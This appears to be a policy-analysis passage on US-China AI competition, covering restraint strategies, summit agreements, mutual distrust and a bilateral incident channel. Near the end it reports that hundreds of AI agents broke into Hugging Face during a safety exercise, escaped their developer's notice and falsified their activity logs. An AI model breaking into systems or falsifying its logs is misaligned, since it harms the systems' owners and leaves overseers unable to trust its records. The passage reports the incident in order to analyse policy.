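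Shared benefits can help in the same way if the rival receives something it can keep. The United States could stop paying China a share of AI profits once it no longer feared China, but taking back chips already installed there would be harder. However, those chips could also train a secret model. American policy currently offers little such assurance. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

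Visible restraint can change a rival's view of a state's intentions, but only if an aggressive state would be unlikely to show the same restraint. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the American government is aggressive. It also believes a peaceful government would be 80% likely to admit inspectors to its largest data centres, and an aggressive one 20% likely. An invitation to inspect would lower China's estimate from 50% to 20%. A friendly speech would leave it at 50%, because both kinds of government would be equally likely to give one.

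A government that wants to show restraint must also restrain its companies, because foreign observers may treat a private developer's work as the state's. Chinese military researchers did this with DeepMind.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would make this commitment official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

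Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so his strategy has three more parts:

- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes, which he expects to matter more than information about foreign armed forces.
- **Investment.** It would keep developing and using AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
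- **Resilience.** It would disperse and defend its AI facilities, improve cybersecurity, protect infrastructure such as power grids, and prepare the population to cope with disruption. He considers this the most important part.

The strategy relies on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He thinks biology is too complex for quick breakthroughs and that manufacturers will need years to turn some advances into products. He therefore sees the main danger as a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that causes harm by itself, which bombing a rival's data centres would do little to address. He acknowledges that leaders who expect a sudden shift in power may still act rashly, and that his assessment would change if one breakthrough threatened a country with strategic defeat.

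Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose building a resilient AI industry and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, while keeping as many options as possible open for American leaders. Mazarr also proposes pledges of restraint.

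Neither strategy limits training, so a state that secretly trained a powerful model would break no rule. Under Mazarr's, American intelligence agencies would look for the project, and American investment would make the project less likely to produce a decisive lead. Rideout implies that the United States would prepare for the weapons such a project might create, whether or not anyone discovered it. Better cybersecurity would make theft harder. If a state broke the pledge and attacked, it would face dispersed targets and an opponent that could still retaliate.

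Both strategies can tolerate a missed violation better than a treaty can, because they do not depend on finding every hidden project in time. But neither slows the race. If one country invests to avoid falling behind, the other will see a reason to invest more.

The pledge also gives a trailing state only limited protection. It would make an attack on that state's data centres less likely, but it would not constrain what the leader did after winning. Beijing might ask why a promise to leave its AI progress alone did not cover export controls. If automated research produced several years of progress in a few months, defences designed for gradual change might fail.

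### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point, and KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that it was the first time China had said so. The statement addresses the fear that a machine might start a nuclear war, but it gives neither country a way to check the other's command system.

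During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. They settled on a form for the talks when Xi visited Washington in September. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The fact sheet also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two agreements.

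Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They do not restrain AI development and include no verification or enforcement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As far as is known, the meeting produced mostly remarks. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he didn't say what they would contain or when the governments would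 negotiate them.

Bessent described a more specific understanding to CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

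Earlier that day, Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration called for talks on reducing nuclear risks, but none of the four points listed in HeadTopics' *Trump addresses Xi, Putin meeting after 'historic' trilateral summit* (2026) concerned AI. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

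### Doubts on both sides

Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. Before the September summit, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate at all. An earlier Los Angeles Times article describes a further worry that Beijing will win concessions by claiming to be behind, as Washington believes it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and again in negotiations on cybersecurity.

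Chinese officials suspect that the United States wants limits on AI to hold China back. At the first formal AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the American delegation raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated this as an academic concern and turned the discussion to export controls, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to restrict any capability as "a trap".

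The suspicion was still strong in 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested in AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Xi was more conciliatory in September. According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should draw on their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

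Washington has given Beijing reasons for suspicion. It issued the new rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump also wrote in September that whoever wins AI "wins", and a rival that believes him will not expect much restraint from the winner.

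Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told the Los Angeles Times that some people in the United States wonder whether China's focus on practical applications conceals an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". But the newspaper reports that most insiders think China's stated priorities are genuine.

The two governments have more in common on the risk of losing control of AI. In September, China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching American accidents closely and seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks it would be "a huge leap" to conclude from this that Beijing wants a negotiated solution.

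### Response levels and the incident channel

Liu Chong, of a Chinese state-linked research institute, proposes graded response levels instead of a fixed red line. Graded levels suit a technology that improves gradually because governments do not have to choose a single point at which to respond.

It could also help governments act on uncertain evidence. In the earlier monitoring example, a single alarm was right about 30% of the time, and a second independent alarm raised that to 77%. A government might ask for an explanation after the first alarm, demand a visit after the second, and save harsher measures for a confirmed violation. However, a state could stay just below the level that would bring a serious response, and working through the levels uses up breakout time.

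Either government could use the US-Chinese incident channel to ask for an explanation, but experts expect it to deal mainly with accidents and attacks involving AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If their target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

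A prompt message could prevent that mistake if Beijing had reason to believe it. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 40% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. The table shows how that estimate would change under different hypothetical assumptions about American reporting.

| Chance that Washington reports a real accident | Chance that it calls a deliberate attack an accident | Beijing's estimate of a deliberate attack after a message | After silence |
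|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% | 48% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, a message reassures Beijing, but silence makes it much more suspicious. Washington cannot send a message if it does not know about the accident. OpenAI did not know its agents had escaped until Hugging Face told it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Triolo says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcement left this threshold unclear.

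A communication channel between rivals cannot reveal a secret training project, because each government decides what to report. If a hidden project caused an accident abroad, the government behind it would have to choose between explaining the accident and keeping the project secret. A rival could ask about a suspicious data centre, but it would still need inspectors or its own intelligence to check the answer.

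A government could also misuse the channel by blaming a deliberate theft of model weights on a runaway agent. Investigators could check that excuse against the agent's activity logs, but the logs might expose a developer's secrets. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. Logs can also be wrong, as when the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified theirs.
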